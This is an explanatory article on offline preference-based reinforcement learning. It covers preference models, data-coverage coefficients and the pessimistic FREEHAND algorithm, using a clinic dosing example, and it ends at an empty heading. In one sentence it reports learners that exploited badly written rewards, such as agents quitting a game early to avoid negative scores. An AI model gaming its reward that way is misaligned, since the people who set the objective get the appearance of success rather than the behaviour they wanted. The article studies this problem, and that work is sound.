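# Offline preference-based reinforcement learning: unknown preference models and data coverage

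## Learning a policy from a fixed record of preferences

Offline preference-based reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm learns how to act from a fixed record of human judgements or choices. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner tries things out and receives a reward, a number that scores what it does. Here the learner is given no reward, so it has to infer from the record what people want and then find behaviour that achieves it, without running new trials or asking people more questions.

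The approach exists because rewards are hard to write down. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of a household robot and a car in city traffic, for which it is unclear what a suitable reward would look like. It also describes learners that exploited badly written rewards, such as agents that quit a game early to avoid negative scores. People can often recognise good behaviour that they could not specify. Comparing behaviours is also usually easier than demonstrating them. *PrefO2O* (2026), a paper on transferring learned preferences, points out that a comparison needs only a relative judgement, while a demonstration needs precise guidance for each action.

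### The decision problem

For example, a clinic might treat a chronic illness in courses of four weekly visits. At each visit the doctor examines the patient, whose condition is the *state* s, and chooses a dose, the *action* a. The patient's condition a week later depends partly on the dose and partly on chance. The *transitions* are the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action. A complete course is a *trajectory*, τ = (s₁, a₁, …, s_H, a_H), and the number of steps in it is the *horizon* H, here four. A *policy* π is a rule, possibly randomized, for choosing the dose at every visit.

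Each trajectory has a true reward r(τ), which measures how good the course was. The reward is *additive* if every week earns its own score and the scores add up to the total: r(τ) = r₁(s₁, a₁) + … + r_H(s_H, a_H). A doctor may consider two relapses in one course far more than twice as bad as one, and then no sum of weekly scores based on the patient's current condition will reproduce her view. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the method FREEHAND, allows rewards that depend on the whole trajectory in this way. The best policy may then have to depend on the patient's whole history, whereas under an additive reward the current state is enough.

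The *expected reward* of a policy, J(π), is the average of r(τ) over all the courses that the policy would produce. The *optimal policy* has the highest J. The *long-run value* of a single decision, Q(s, a), is the expected total reward from this visit to the end of the course if the doctor gives dose a now and follows her policy afterwards, so a dose that makes the patient miserable for a week can still have a high value.

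*Suboptimality* measures how far a learned policy falls short:

SubOpt = J(target policy) − J(learned policy).

If the target policy earns 8 on average and the learned one earns 6.5, the suboptimality is 1.5. Zhan and colleagues let the target be any policy one wants to match. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li, Yang and Wang, 2023), which proposes the method DCPPO, uses the optimal policy as the target. Both definitions depend on the true reward, which nobody observes, so a clinic could not compute its own suboptimality from the record. A theorem can still guarantee that, if its assumptions hold, the suboptimality is at most ε with high probability for a given number of trajectories.

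### What "offline" rules out

Kaufmann and colleagues describe the usual form of learning from human feedback as a loop in which the learner acts, shows some of its behaviour to a person, refits its reward estimate to the person's answers, and acts again. This loop can expose errors in the estimate. If the estimated reward for an unusual treatment is too high, the learner starts to use that treatment, a person sees the result and prefers the alternative, and the next fit lowers the estimate.

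An offline learner can neither try new actions nor request new comparisons. For example, it cannot give a patient an untried dose to see what happens, or ask the doctor to compare two courses of treatment that she has never compared. The first restriction is common wherever a bad policy does damage. Che (2025) names healthcare and autonomous driving in *A Tutorial*, an introduction to the theory of offline reinforcement learning. The second restriction arises because human feedback is expensive and slow, which Zhan and colleagues give as a reason to study the offline case.

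### Two kinds of record

One kind of record holds comparisons, each consisting of two trajectories and a label for the one the person preferred. For example, a comparison might contain two anonymised treatment courses and a note that the doctor preferred the second. Zhan and colleagues assume that the trajectories on each side of the pair are drawn independently from a *logging distribution*, the distribution over trajectories produced by the data collection.

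*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard dataset as a large pool of trajectories without rewards, plus labels on pairs of short segments cut from that pool, with a third label for ties. Most methods fit a reward to the labelled pairs, use it to score the whole pool, and then run an ordinary offline algorithm on the scored data. The labelled part can be very small. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a public dataset with at most 500 preferences. A script computes all its labels from the true reward, except on one simulated hopping task, where people gave them. Results from scripted labels are much stronger evidence about the learning algorithm than about whether people judge in the way the algorithm assumes.

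The other kind of record contains no comparisons at all. It lists the states that a person met and the actions that she chose: the doctor's case notes, with the patient's condition and the dose at each visit, and no word on whether the course went well. DCPPO learns from notes like these. To get from choices to wishes, Li and colleagues borrow the *dynamic discrete choice model* from econometrics. It describes a person who looks ahead but does not always pick the best option, and who takes each action with probability

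P(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′),

where the sum runs over all available actions a′. This is the *softmax* rule. If three doses have long-run values of 2, 1 and 0, the doctor prescribes them 67, 24 and 9 per cent of the time. The values in the formula are her own, and they include a discount factor between 0 and 1 for how much she cares about later weeks. At 0 she thinks only of the present visit.

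Case notes are easy to collect because they accumulate without anyone being asked for judgements, but they are less reliable evidence of what people want. Writing about learning from demonstrations in general, Kaufmann and colleagues argue that people often do not act as they would want a machine to act, and that behaviour alone does not generally determine a reward robustly. For example, under the softmax rule, a doctor who prescribed the low dose all spring because the pharmacy had run out of the high one would appear to value the low dose.

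### From hidden rewards to recorded judgements

A *preference model* is the rule that turns hidden rewards or values into the probability of a judgement or choice. The softmax rule is one such model. For comparisons, Zhan and colleagues assume

P(second preferred) = Φ(r(second) − r(first)),

where Φ is the *link function*, an increasing function that maps a difference in reward to a probability. The most common choice is the logistic curve, Φ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which gives the *Bradley-Terry model*.

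| Reward of second course minus reward of first | Probability that the doctor prefers the second |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.95 |

The two models are closely related, because with only two doses to choose from, the softmax rule is the logistic curve applied to the difference in their long-run values.

The doctor's inconsistency is useful because she wavers more when two courses are close, so how often she prefers one indicates how much better it is. If she always preferred the better course, however slight its advantage, her labels would reveal only the order. A split of 73 to 27 points to a difference of about 1, and a split of 95 to 5 to a difference of about 3, but making these estimates requires already knowing the curve that relates splits to differences.

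Comparisons cannot reveal the absolute level of reward, however many are collected. If 10 is added to the reward of every course, the formula becomes Φ((r(second) + 10) − (r(first) + 10)), in which the tens cancel, so every label is exactly as probable as before. Ren and Xie (2026) note in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that such a shift is undetectable but harmless, because it raises the expected reward of every policy by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. However, if the record compares only active treatments with one another, the learner cannot tell whether any of them is better than no treatment. When FREEHAND scores a policy, it accounts for the missing level by subtracting the average reward of a *reference distribution*, a fixed distribution over trajectories.

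Choices also don't fully determine long-run values. Adding a constant to the long-run values of all the doses available in a given state leaves the doctor's choice probabilities unchanged, and the constant may differ from state to state. Li and colleagues resolve this ambiguity by assuming that in every state, one particular action has value zero.

### Fitting the reward by maximum likelihood

Both methods begin with *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the explanation under which the recorded labels or choices would have been most probable. Suppose the doctor compared the same two courses 100 times and preferred the second 73 times. A candidate reward that rates the courses equal gives every label a probability of 0.50. A candidate that puts the second course 1 ahead gives a probability of 0.73 to each of the 73 labels favouring that course and 0.27 to each of the other 27. The probability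 of the exact sequence of labels is the product of the 100 individual probabilities, and it is about 59,000 times higher under a difference of 1 than under no difference. A difference of 3 does worse than either, because it gives each of the 27 contrary labels a probability of only about 0.05. In practice the algorithm adds the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities, which selects the same candidate.

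Real records hardly ever repeat a pair, so the learner needs a way to connect one comparison with another. The *reward class*, the set of reward functions that the learner considers, provides that connection. It might contain all weighted sums of a few clinical measurements, or all functions that a certain neural network can represent. A label about one patient then affects the estimated reward for similar patients. Zhan and colleagues assume that the true reward belongs to the class. DCPPO applies the same principle to choices. It finds the long-run values that make the doctor's recorded doses most probable, then uses those values to estimate the weekly rewards.

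Kaufmann and colleagues warn that a reward that fits the preference data well can still lead to a suboptimal policy, because the fitting step only tests how well the reward compares trajectories, while the reward is later used to train a policy.

### Three things "unknown" can mean

Writers on the subject often call the preference model unknown, and the word covers three quite different situations.

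In FREEHAND, the reward is unknown but the link function Φ is known. The algorithm's likelihood step uses Φ to turn each candidate reward into probabilities, so without Φ there would be nothing to maximise. Kaufmann and colleagues list Φ among the method's assumptions in their summary table, although they also credit the method with handling "more general unknown human feedback models". The method is general in that it allows a wide range of reward functions and lets the user replace the logistic link with another suitable function.

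DCPPO treats the rewards and long-run values as unknown and estimates how much the doctor values each dose. It assumes, without testing, that she chooses by softmax, and it takes her discount factor as given.

In the remaining case, it is unknown which link function, if any, connects rewards to judgements. Neither FREEHAND nor DCPPO learns the function's form from the data, and their guarantees do not cover this case. Some work drops the link function altogether, partly because any link applied to reward differences rules out cycles, in which a person prefers B to A, C to B and A to C.

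The choice of curve can change the decision as well as the units of the reward. Suppose the doctor prefers course B to course A in 73 per cent of comparisons, and course C to course A in 95 per cent. The logistic link puts B about 1 above A and C about 3 above A. Another standard link, the cumulative curve of the normal distribution, gives 0.61 and 1.64. Suppose also that a risky drug leads to course C with probability 0.35 and to course A otherwise. Under the logistic link, the drug has a higher expected reward than getting B for certain, since 0.35 × 3 is more than 1. Under the normal link, its expected reward is lower, since 0.35 × 1.64 is less than 0.61.

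### Why gaps in the record do more harm than in ordinary prediction

An ordinary prediction model, such as one that reads scans, normally faces new cases much like those it learned from. A type of scan that was rare in training will be rare in use, so errors on it add little to the average error. This doesn't hold for a learned policy, because its actions affect which situations arise. If it favours high doses in the second week, some patients will reach the third week in a condition that appears nowhere in the case notes. According to Che, ordinary prediction succeeds if the data vary in every direction the model can represent and the model can represent the truth, but offline reinforcement learning can fail with the same kind of variety, even when the model can represent the long-run values of every policy. The learner also needs to know which sequence of actions leads to the reward.

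Optimisation makes this worse. The learner searches for the policy with the highest estimated reward, and a policy can score highly either because it is good or because its reward is overestimated. Suppose ten treatment policies are equally good, and the fitted reward misjudges each by an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The top-scoring policy will look about 1.5 better than it is, on average. With a hundred policies, the figure is about 2.5. Errors are largest where the record has the least data, so the search favours treatments that were rarely tried, and an offline learner cannot run a trial or ask another question to expose the mistake. FREEHAND and DCPPO both respond with *pessimism*, choosing the policy with the highest value they can guarantee given what the data leave uncertain. Even so, they are guaranteed to do nearly as well as a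 target policy only if the record covers what that policy would do.

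## What it means for data to cover a policy

A *coverage* coefficient bounds how much larger a reward function's error can be on the treatment courses that the target policy would produce than on the doctor's recorded comparisons.

The simplest coverage coefficients compare a trajectory's probability under the target policy with its probability in the data. If a trajectory makes up 20 per cent of what the target policy produces and 5 per cent of the data, its ratio is 4, and an error on it counts four times as much under the target policy as in the data. If no trajectory has a ratio above 4, the average squared error under the target policy is at most four times that in the data, and the root-mean-square error is at most twice as large. A reward estimate with a root-mean-square error of 0.1 on the data therefore has an error of at most 0.2 under the target policy.

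### Ratios for steps and for whole trajectories

The *step coverage coefficient* takes the ratio separately at each visit:

C_st = max over h, s, a of d_h(s, a) / μ_h(s, a).

Here d_h(s, a) is the probability that a patient under the target policy is in condition s at visit h and receives dose a, and μ_h(s, a) is the same probability in the record. Theorists call such a ratio a concentrability coefficient. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits the idea to a 2008 paper by Munos and Szepesvári.

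The *trajectory coverage coefficient* compares complete courses:

C_tr = max over τ of d(τ) / μ(τ).

When the dataset consists of pairs of trajectories, Zhan and colleagues compute both ratios against μ₀, the logging distribution of the first trajectory in each pair, and write μ₁ for the distribution of the second. C_tr is infinite if the target policy can produce a trajectory that has zero probability under μ₀, and C_st is infinite if the same is true of a state-action visit. C_tr is never smaller than C_st, because the probability of a given visit is the sum of the probabilities of all the trajectories that contain it.

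Suppose a trial has H weekly visits, and a fair coin decides at each visit whether the patient gets a full dose or a half dose. If the patient's condition stays the same throughout, a course of treatment is just a sequence of doses. At each visit, the target policy gives the full dose with probability 1 and the trial gives it with probability 1/2, so C_st = 2. A course of only full doses has probability 1 under the target policy and 1/2^H in the trial, so C_tr = 2^H, which is 16 for four visits and 1,024 for ten.

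Proposition 2 of Zhan and colleagues states that for any C of at least 1, there is a problem in which C_st = C and C_tr = C^H. For example, if the trial independently gives the full dose with probability 1/C each week, the ratio is C at every visit and C^H for the whole course. The paper's proof uses a different construction, which gives a more extreme result than the proposition. One group of patients always departs from the target policy exactly once, either at the last visit or at the one before. That group's records include each of the target's individual decisions but never its complete course, so C_tr is infinite while C_st is at most C.

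### One policy or every policy

Both coefficients concern a single target policy. A much stronger requirement, *all-policy coverage*, applies the same bound to the ratio for every policy. Che considers it hard to satisfy and gives the example of the game of Go, where almost every combination of position and move is reachable under some policy. Recording all combinations equally often would meet the requirement, but the coefficient would then grow with the number of positions.

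The coefficient for all-policy coverage can be large however the data is collected. Suppose there are 10,000 combinations of condition and dose at some visit, and for each one there is a policy that reaches it with certainty. The combinations' probabilities in the data add up to 1, so at least one has a probability of 1/10,000 or less, and the coefficient is at least 10,000. In a clinic, all-policy coverage would also require records of doctors giving doses they knew to be dangerous.

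*Single-policy coverage* requires only that the data contain what the target policy does. For ordinary offline learning, where the learner sees the rewards, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* cites a proof by Rashidinejad and colleagues that this is necessary and sufficient. The number of samples needed grows in proportion to the optimal policy's step coefficient, and if that coefficient is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee to beat the policy that produced the data. Steier (2025) qualifies this impossibility result in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, stating that reliable improvement is impossible "without further assumptions". An assumption about the form of the reward can make a large difference.

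Whether single-policy coverage is enough also depends on the learner. A greedy learner picks the policy with the highest estimated reward, so an overestimate for one treatment can mislead it even if the target policy would never use that treatment. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) gives bounds for greedy and pessimistic learners in a one-step problem, where the learner makes a single choice for each case. The greedy bound depends on coverage of every policy that would be optimal under some candidate reward, while the pessimistic bound depends only on coverage of the policy that is optimal under the true reward. However, pessimism is harder to implement, according to the paper.

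These are upper bounds, so they do not on their own prove that greedy learning fails. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives an example where it does, using a problem with four actions in which the data cover the optimal action. The greedy policy's expected suboptimality stays at or above 0.1 however many comparisons the data contain, while the pessimistic policy's shrinks towards zero as the number of comparisons grows.

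The coefficient in *Pointwise or Pairwise* also differs from C_st in being an average. It averages, over cases, the inverse of the probability that the record contains the target's choice. If that probability is 0.5 for half the patients and 0.1 for the other half, the average is 6, whereas the largest ratio is 10. A few badly covered patients therefore weaken a guarantee less when it uses the average.

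### Measuring errors in reward differences

Probability ratios treat each trajectory as unrelated to the others, so they can overstate the coverage problem when the learner's reward class links trajectories. Ren and Xie use the step ratio for simplicity, but note that one could relax it by testing it only against functions in the relevant class. Zhan and colleagues define a coefficient of this kind for preference comparisons.

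For a candidate reward r, let e(τ) be the true reward of a course minus the candidate's, which is the amount by which the candidate underrates it. The *reward-class coverage coefficient* is

C_r = max over r in the class of E[e(τ) − e(τ′)] / √E[(e(τ⁰) − e(τ¹))²],

or zero if that is negative. In the numerator, τ comes from the target policy and τ′ from the reference distribution. In the denominator, τ⁰ and τ¹ are the two courses of a recorded pair. Suppose a candidate misjudges the reward differences in recorded pairs by 0.2, in root-mean-square terms, and underrates the target policy's advantage over the reference by 0.6. Its ratio is 3, and C_r is the largest ratio that any candidate in the class reaches.

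Adding a constant to a candidate reward changes neither the numerator nor the denominator. The numerator counts only how much a candidate underrates the policy, because a pessimistic learner passes over a good policy when some reward that still fits the data underrates it.

If the reference distribution is μ₁, C_r is at most √C_tr for every reward class. An average is never larger than the corresponding root mean square, so the numerator of C_r is at most the root mean square of e(τ) − e(τ′), with τ from the target policy and τ′ from μ₁. Recorded pairs also have a second course from μ₁, so replacing μ₀ with the target policy changes only the first course. This makes no pair more than C_tr times as probable, so the root-mean-square error grows by a factor of at most √C_tr. C_r equals √C_tr if, for example, the target policy always produces the same course, the clinic compares every recorded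 course with one other fixed course, and the class contains every possible function.

If the reference is the target policy's own distribution, the two averages in the numerator cancel and C_r is zero, even if the data contain nothing useful about the target policy. The zero means only that a learner who already knows how to reproduce the reference behaviour can fall back on it. FREEHAND is therefore guaranteed to do at least as well as its reference. Zhan and colleagues recommend using one of the two logging distributions as the reference, which protects the learner from doing worse than the people whose behaviour it learned from.

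### The randomised trial, worked through

Now suppose both courses in every pair are drawn independently from the coin-flip trial. The reference is μ₁, and the reward is a sum over weeks, so a candidate's error is too. Let δ_h be the amount by which the candidate underestimates the benefit of a full dose over a half dose in week h.

The target policy gives a full dose every week, while the reference policy does so half the time. The candidate therefore underestimates the target policy's advantage by (δ₁ + … + δ_H)/2.

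The two patients in a recorded pair got the same dose in week h with probability 1/2, in which case that week adds no error. Otherwise the week adds δ_h or −δ_h with equal probability, so its mean squared error is δ_h²/2. The weeks are independent, so their mean squares add, and the root-mean-square error on recorded pairs is √((δ₁² + … + δ_H²)/2).

The ratio of the two is largest when the candidate makes the same error δ every week, because those errors all accumulate on the target policy but partly cancel in the recorded pairs. The numerator is then Hδ/2 and the denominator δ√(H/2), which gives

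C_r = √(H/2).

For ten visits, C_r is about 2.2, while its upper bound √C_tr is 32. The number of comparisons in FREEHAND's guarantee grows with the square of C_r, so, all else equal, a clinic that used the bound in place of C_r would plan for about 200 times as many comparisons as it needs (1,024/5).

The saving comes from estimating the benefit of a full dose in each week and adding up the results. A record of 500 pairs has a 38 per cent chance of containing no unbroken course of full doses. But in any given week, the two patients' doses differ in about 250 of the pairs, so the learner can estimate the value of the unbroken course even if no patient in the record received it.

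A larger reward class weakens this inference. The same calculation gives C_r for other classes in the ten-week trial:

| What the reward may depend on | C_r |
|---|---|
| The first week's dose only | 0.7 |
| Every week's dose, added up | 2.2 |
| The same, plus an interaction between every pair of weeks | 5.2 |
| The whole course, in any way | 22.6 |

The data are identical in every row, so whether a dataset covers a policy depends on which rewards the learner considers possible. Even in the last row, C_r is below the bound of 32 because both courses in each pair vary.

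The low figures are trustworthy only if the true reward belongs to the class. Suppose an unbroken run of ten full doses cures the patient and is worth an extra 5, on top of the weekly scores. An additive reward cannot represent this bonus. Leaving it out causes a root-mean-square error of only about 0.22 on recorded pairs, because so few courses earn it. But the target policy earns it every time, so the candidate undervalues that policy by about 5. The additive class still has a C_r of 2.2, but this figure is now meaningless because the calculation assumed that every possible error was additive. A good fit to the recorded data would not reveal the problem.

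When rewards are additive, a similar argument works beyond coin flips. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) uses one in a proof about learning from scores for whole trajectories. If the total error is small on most recorded trajectories, the steps where it could be large must be rare in the data. Step coverage makes those steps rare under the target policy too, and the total error is small on any trajectory that avoids all of them.

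### Linear rewards

C_r has a simple formula when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the number of full doses or the number of relapses. Let g be the average features under the target policy minus the average features under the reference. Let Σ be the average, over recorded pairs, of xxᵀ, where x is the vector of feature differences between the two courses. The linear coefficient is

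C_lin = √(gᵀ Σ⁻¹ g).

With a single feature, C_lin is the target policy's departure from the reference divided by the typical difference within a recorded pair. Suppose the target policy raises the average dose by 2 mg. If paired patients typically differ by 4 mg, C_lin is 0.5. If they typically differ by 0.1 mg, C_lin is 20, and the learner has to extrapolate from tiny differences to a large one. With several features, C_lin is large when the target policy departs from the reference in a direction along which recorded pairs rarely differ.

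The randomised trial has one feature per week, equal to 1 for a full dose. Every entry of g is 1/2, and Σ has 1/2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the formula gives √(H/2) again.

Zhu and colleagues proved guarantees with a coefficient of the same form for this linear case before FREEHAND appeared. Zhan and colleagues show that their own coefficient is at most C_lin when they compute its denominator from the actual recorded pairs. Their guarantee therefore recovers the earlier one for linear rewards under the Bradley-Terry model, up to logarithmic factors.

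### Why the recorded pairs have to differ

A record can contain many examples of every relevant course of treatment and still not show which is better. Suppose a clinic uses two drugs, and the doctor only compares patients who took the same one. Both drugs are common in the record, so C_tr is small. But a candidate reward that underrates every course of the first drug by 5 predicts all the labels as well as the true reward does, because the error cancels within each pair. No number of such comparisons will show which drug is better. Zhan and colleagues exclude this situation by assuming that the two courses in each pair are drawn independently, so some pairs mix the drugs. The bound of √C_tr depends on this assumption.

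Step coverage has a similar weakness. Suppose the ten-week trial instead gives every patient exactly five full doses, in random order. Half the patients still get a full dose each week, so C_st is still 2. But because any two patients have had the same number of full doses, comparing them can show in which weeks a full dose helps most, but not whether full doses are better than half doses overall. For the policy that always gives the full dose, C_r is infinite even though the reward is additive.

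A feature that never varies within pairs is harmless if the target policy doesn't change it either. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two actions whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The first feature is the same for both, so the learner can't estimate its weight from comparisons. The coefficient can become arbitrarily large if the learner estimates the first action's absolute reward, but it is at most 1 if the learner first subtracts the second action's features. Their rule of thumb is to subtract the feature vector that occurs most often in the data.

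The same example shows that a standard check from ordinary offline learning can mislead here. The check, which Che calls feature coverage, requires the recorded features to vary in every direction. The features (1, 1) and (1, 0) meet this condition because they span both dimensions, but their difference, (0, 1), covers only one.

Two treatments don't have to be compared directly, however. When each treatment has its own separate reward, Zhu and colleagues show that it is enough for the comparisons to form a connected graph, meaning that a chain of compared pairs links any two treatments. If the doctor compares A with B and B with C, the learner can work out how A compares with C. With half the comparisons on each link, C_lin for A against C is 2, whereas it would be 1 if every comparison were between A and C, so the chain needs about four times as many comparisons for the same precision.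 If the doctor compares only A with B and C with D, all four treatments are in the data but the learner can't tell whether A is better than C.

### Which coefficients can be estimated

If the target is the optimal policy, nobody can calculate any of these coefficients exactly, because that policy is still unknown. FREEHAND can still run, since it doesn't need the coefficient as an input, but its user won't know how strong the guarantee is. If the target is a known policy, such as a published treatment guideline, the user can learn more about its coverage, though how much depends on the coefficient.

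C_tr depends on how the target policy and the recorded doctors choose doses, because the patients' responses have the same probabilities in both cases and cancel from the ratio. The dosing probabilities are known exactly in a randomised trial, but an analyst has to estimate them from ordinary case notes, and the errors multiply. If each weekly ratio is 10 per cent too high, the ratio for a ten-week course is about 2.6 times its true value. C_st also depends on the transitions, because it requires the probability that the target policy leads to each condition. The record contains little information about those transitions where coverage is poor.

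C_r depends on the true reward, which is unobserved. An analyst can still bound C_r from above by substituting each reward in the class for the true one and taking the largest result, provided the true reward is in the class. This maximisation is difficult for a neural network. For linear rewards, C_lin depends on neither the true weights nor the labels. An analyst who can compute the target policy's average features can therefore calculate C_lin before the doctor has judged any pairs, and can see which further comparisons would reduce it most.

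Steier recommends estimating substitutes for coverage, such as density ratios and *leverage scores*, which measure how far a feature vector lies outside the range of the data. If they indicate poor coverage, he advises against deploying a new policy until more data are available. For comparisons, the leverage score has to use feature differences within recorded pairs, because a score based on single courses would not reveal the gap in the data from the clinic that never compared its two drugs.

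## FREEHAND: planning against the worst plausible reward

FREEHAND puts pessimism into practice by judging every policy under the least favourable reward that still fits the doctor's comparisons.

### How one lucky comparison misleads a learner

Suppose a clinic offers three courses of treatment, A, B and C, with rewards between 0 and 3, and the doctor's judgements follow the logistic link. She has compared A with B 1,000 times and preferred A 731 times. She has compared C with B only once and preferred C.

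Maximum likelihood puts A 1 unit above B, because a difference of 1 gives A a 73.1 per cent chance of winning. C has only one comparison, a win over B. The further C is above B, the more probable that label becomes, so the best-fitting reward puts C 3 units above B, the most the range allows. A learner that treats this reward as correct gives every patient C.

The label could easily be a fluke. If C is really 1 unit worse than B, the doctor still prefers C in 27 per cent of single comparisons, and each time that happens the learner picks a course 2 units worse than A. Another million comparisons of A with B would not help. Zhan and colleagues note that the practical algorithms in a 2017 survey by Wirth and colleagues likewise typically fit a reward and then optimise it without allowing for uncertainty. They cite Zhu and colleagues' lower bound for greedy learners as proof that such algorithms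 can fail.

A pessimistic learner also considers rewards that fit slightly less well. Suppose it accepts any reward whose log-likelihood is within 2 of the maximum, which means the recorded labels are at least e⁻² ≈ 0.14 times as probable as under the best fit. Lowering A's advantage over B from 1 to 0.86 reaches this limit, because small changes in probability add up over 1,000 labels. C's advantage can fall from 3 to −1.91 before reaching the limit, because only one label becomes less probable (0.13 instead of 0.95).

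| Course | Best-fitting advantage over B | Guaranteed advantage over B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3.00 | −1.91 |

Of the three courses, A has the best guarantee, so the pessimistic learner picks A. FREEHAND also considers policies that choose at random, and the best of these gives C to about 1 per cent of patients, which raises the guarantee from 0.86 to 0.87. The guarantee rises because the same reward function must apply to both courses, and one that uses the whole allowance to lower the value of A has none left to lower the value of C.

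Pessimism leads to a worse choice when the lucky label was right. If C really is 3 units better than B, a clinic that chooses A gets 2 units less per patient than it would with C, and it cannot discover this from a fixed record.

### The linear method that came first

Zhu and colleagues introduced this kind of pessimism for comparisons, in the case where the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. Their confidence set is an ellipsoid around the best-fitting weights θ̂. It contains every weight vector θ with

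√((θ − θ̂)ᵀ Σ (θ − θ̂)) ≤ ρ,

where Σ is the matrix of feature differences from the definition of C_lin, computed on the recorded pairs. The left-hand side is the root-mean-square disagreement between θ and θ̂ about the reward differences in those pairs. Zhu and colleagues show that with n comparisons, a radius ρ proportional to √((d + log(1/δ))/n) is large enough for the ellipsoid to contain the true weights with probability at least 1 − δ.

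If nothing else constrains the weights, the worst case over an ellipsoid has a simple formula:

guaranteed advantage = estimated advantage − ρ × C_lin.

Each policy's penalty is proportional to its coverage coefficient. In the clinic, with one feature for A and one for C, C_lin is about 1 for A and 31.6 for C, because C appears in only one of the 1,001 pairs. With a radius of 0.1, the guaranteed advantage over B is 0.90 for A and −0.16 for C.

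An ellipsoidal confidence set makes sense when the reward is linear in its weights. In a neural network, two very different sets of weights can represent the same reward, so distance from the best-fitting weights is a poor measure of how well a candidate reward explains the labels. FREEHAND instead defines its confidence set by the likelihood of the labels, which works for any reward class that assigns probabilities to labels.

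### The algorithm step by step

Zhan and colleagues' algorithm takes as input N labelled pairs, a reward class, the link function Φ, the transitions, a slack ζ and a reference distribution μ_ref. It has three steps.

1. Find the reward r̂ in the class that maximises the log-likelihood L(r), the sum over all recorded pairs of the logarithm of the probability that r gives to the doctor's label.
2. Form the *confidence set*, which contains every reward r in the class with L(r) ≥ L(r̂) − ζ.
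3. Return the policy π that maximises

min over r in the confidence set of [J(π; r) − E r(τ)],

where J(π; r) is the expected reward of π if r were the true reward, and the average E r(τ) is over trajectories from μ_ref.

The third step takes a separate minimum for each policy. In the clinic, the reward that is worst for A puts C 3 units above B, while the reward that is worst for C puts A 1 unit above B. The learner therefore cannot compute a single "pessimistic reward" and pass it to an ordinary planning algorithm.

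The slack must be large enough to keep the true reward in the set, but a larger slack weakens every guarantee. In the theory, the slack ζ is proportional to log(𝒩/δ), where δ is the accepted probability of failure and 𝒩 measures the size of the reward class. For realistic classes, ζ is larger than the 2 used in the example. With a slack of 10, the guaranteed advantage over B would be 0.69 for A and −2.27 for C, so the learner would still choose A over C.

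### What the reference distribution is for

Because comparisons leave the overall level of reward free, a policy's worst-case reward is not a meaningful score on its own. For example, imagine that only two rewards remain in the confidence set:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Candidate 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.2 |

Both candidates put A 1 unit above B, so no number of comparisons between A and B can tell the candidates apart. The lowest reward is 1 for A and 1.2 for C, so a learner that maximized the lowest reward would choose C. But under candidate 2, C is 1.8 units worse than A. C's lowest reward is higher than A's only because candidate 2 measures rewards from a higher baseline. A's advantage over B is 1 under both candidates, while C's is 1.5 under candidate 1 and −0.8 under candidate 2. A learner that maximizes the lowest advantage over B therefore chooses A, which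 is at most 0.5 units worse than C.

Cheng and colleagues had already subtracted the value of a reference policy in a 2022 method for ordinary offline learning. Zhan and colleagues call the similarity superficial because the earlier method used the subtraction to get a robustness result.

Any fixed reference removes the arbitrary level, but a bad one can lead to a poor choice of course. If the clinic used C as its reference, C's advantage would be zero under every reward. A's worst-case advantage over C would be −2.14, because C scores so high under the best-fitting reward. FREEHAND would therefore choose C, even though the data provide the least information about it.

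Zhan and colleagues recommend using a logging distribution as the reference, which protects the clinic from doing worse than its own records. A policy that reproduces the reference has an advantage of zero over it under every reward, so its worst case is zero. FREEHAND picks the policy with the best worst case, which must therefore be at least zero. If the true reward is in the confidence set, the chosen policy's true advantage over the reference is also at least zero, however few comparisons there are and however poor the coverage.

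This argument requires that some policy can reproduce the reference. Recovery depends partly on chance, so if the clinic kept records only of patients who recovered, no policy could reproduce those records and the guarantee would fail.

In practice the clinic knows its logging distribution only through the recorded courses, so it replaces the average reward under the reference with a sample average. Zhan and colleagues calculate that a sample size of order 1/ε² makes the resulting error negligible for a target suboptimality of at most ε.

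### The guarantee

Theorem 1 of Zhan and colleagues states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(target policy) − J(learned policy) ≤ √(c · C_r² · κ² · log(𝒩/δ) / N).

N is the number of comparisons, c is an unspecified constant, and κ depends on the link function and the range of the reward. 𝒩 is the *bracketing number* of the reward class, which is roughly the number of sets of label predictions from the class that can be told apart at a resolution of 1/N. For linear rewards with d features under the logistic link, log 𝒩 grows roughly in proportion to d.

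The theorem makes five assumptions:

- The labels follow a known link function Φ, applied to the difference in true reward.
- The true reward belongs to the reward class.
- Every reward in the class lies between 0 and a known maximum r_max.
- The recorded pairs are independent draws, with one course from μ₀ and the other from μ₁.
- The learner knows the transitions.

It also takes for granted that the algorithm solves the optimisation in its third step exactly.

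Because c is unspecified, a clinic can't use the theorem to calculate how many comparisons to collect, but the theorem does show how that number grows. Bringing the suboptimality below ε requires N proportional to C_r² κ² log(𝒩/δ)/ε², so halving ε takes about four times as many comparisons. Greater certainty requires a smaller increase, since cutting δ from 5 per cent to 0.05 per cent adds only 4.6 to the logarithm.

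FREEHAND does not take a target policy as input, and its bound holds for all targets at once. The learned policy's reward is therefore guaranteed relative to whichever target best combines high reward and good coverage. In the clinic, C_r is about 1 for the policy that always gives A and about 32 for the one that always gives C. To guarantee the same maximum shortfall in reward against the always-C policy as against the always-A policy, the clinic would need about 1,000 times as many comparisons.

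### Why the guarantee holds

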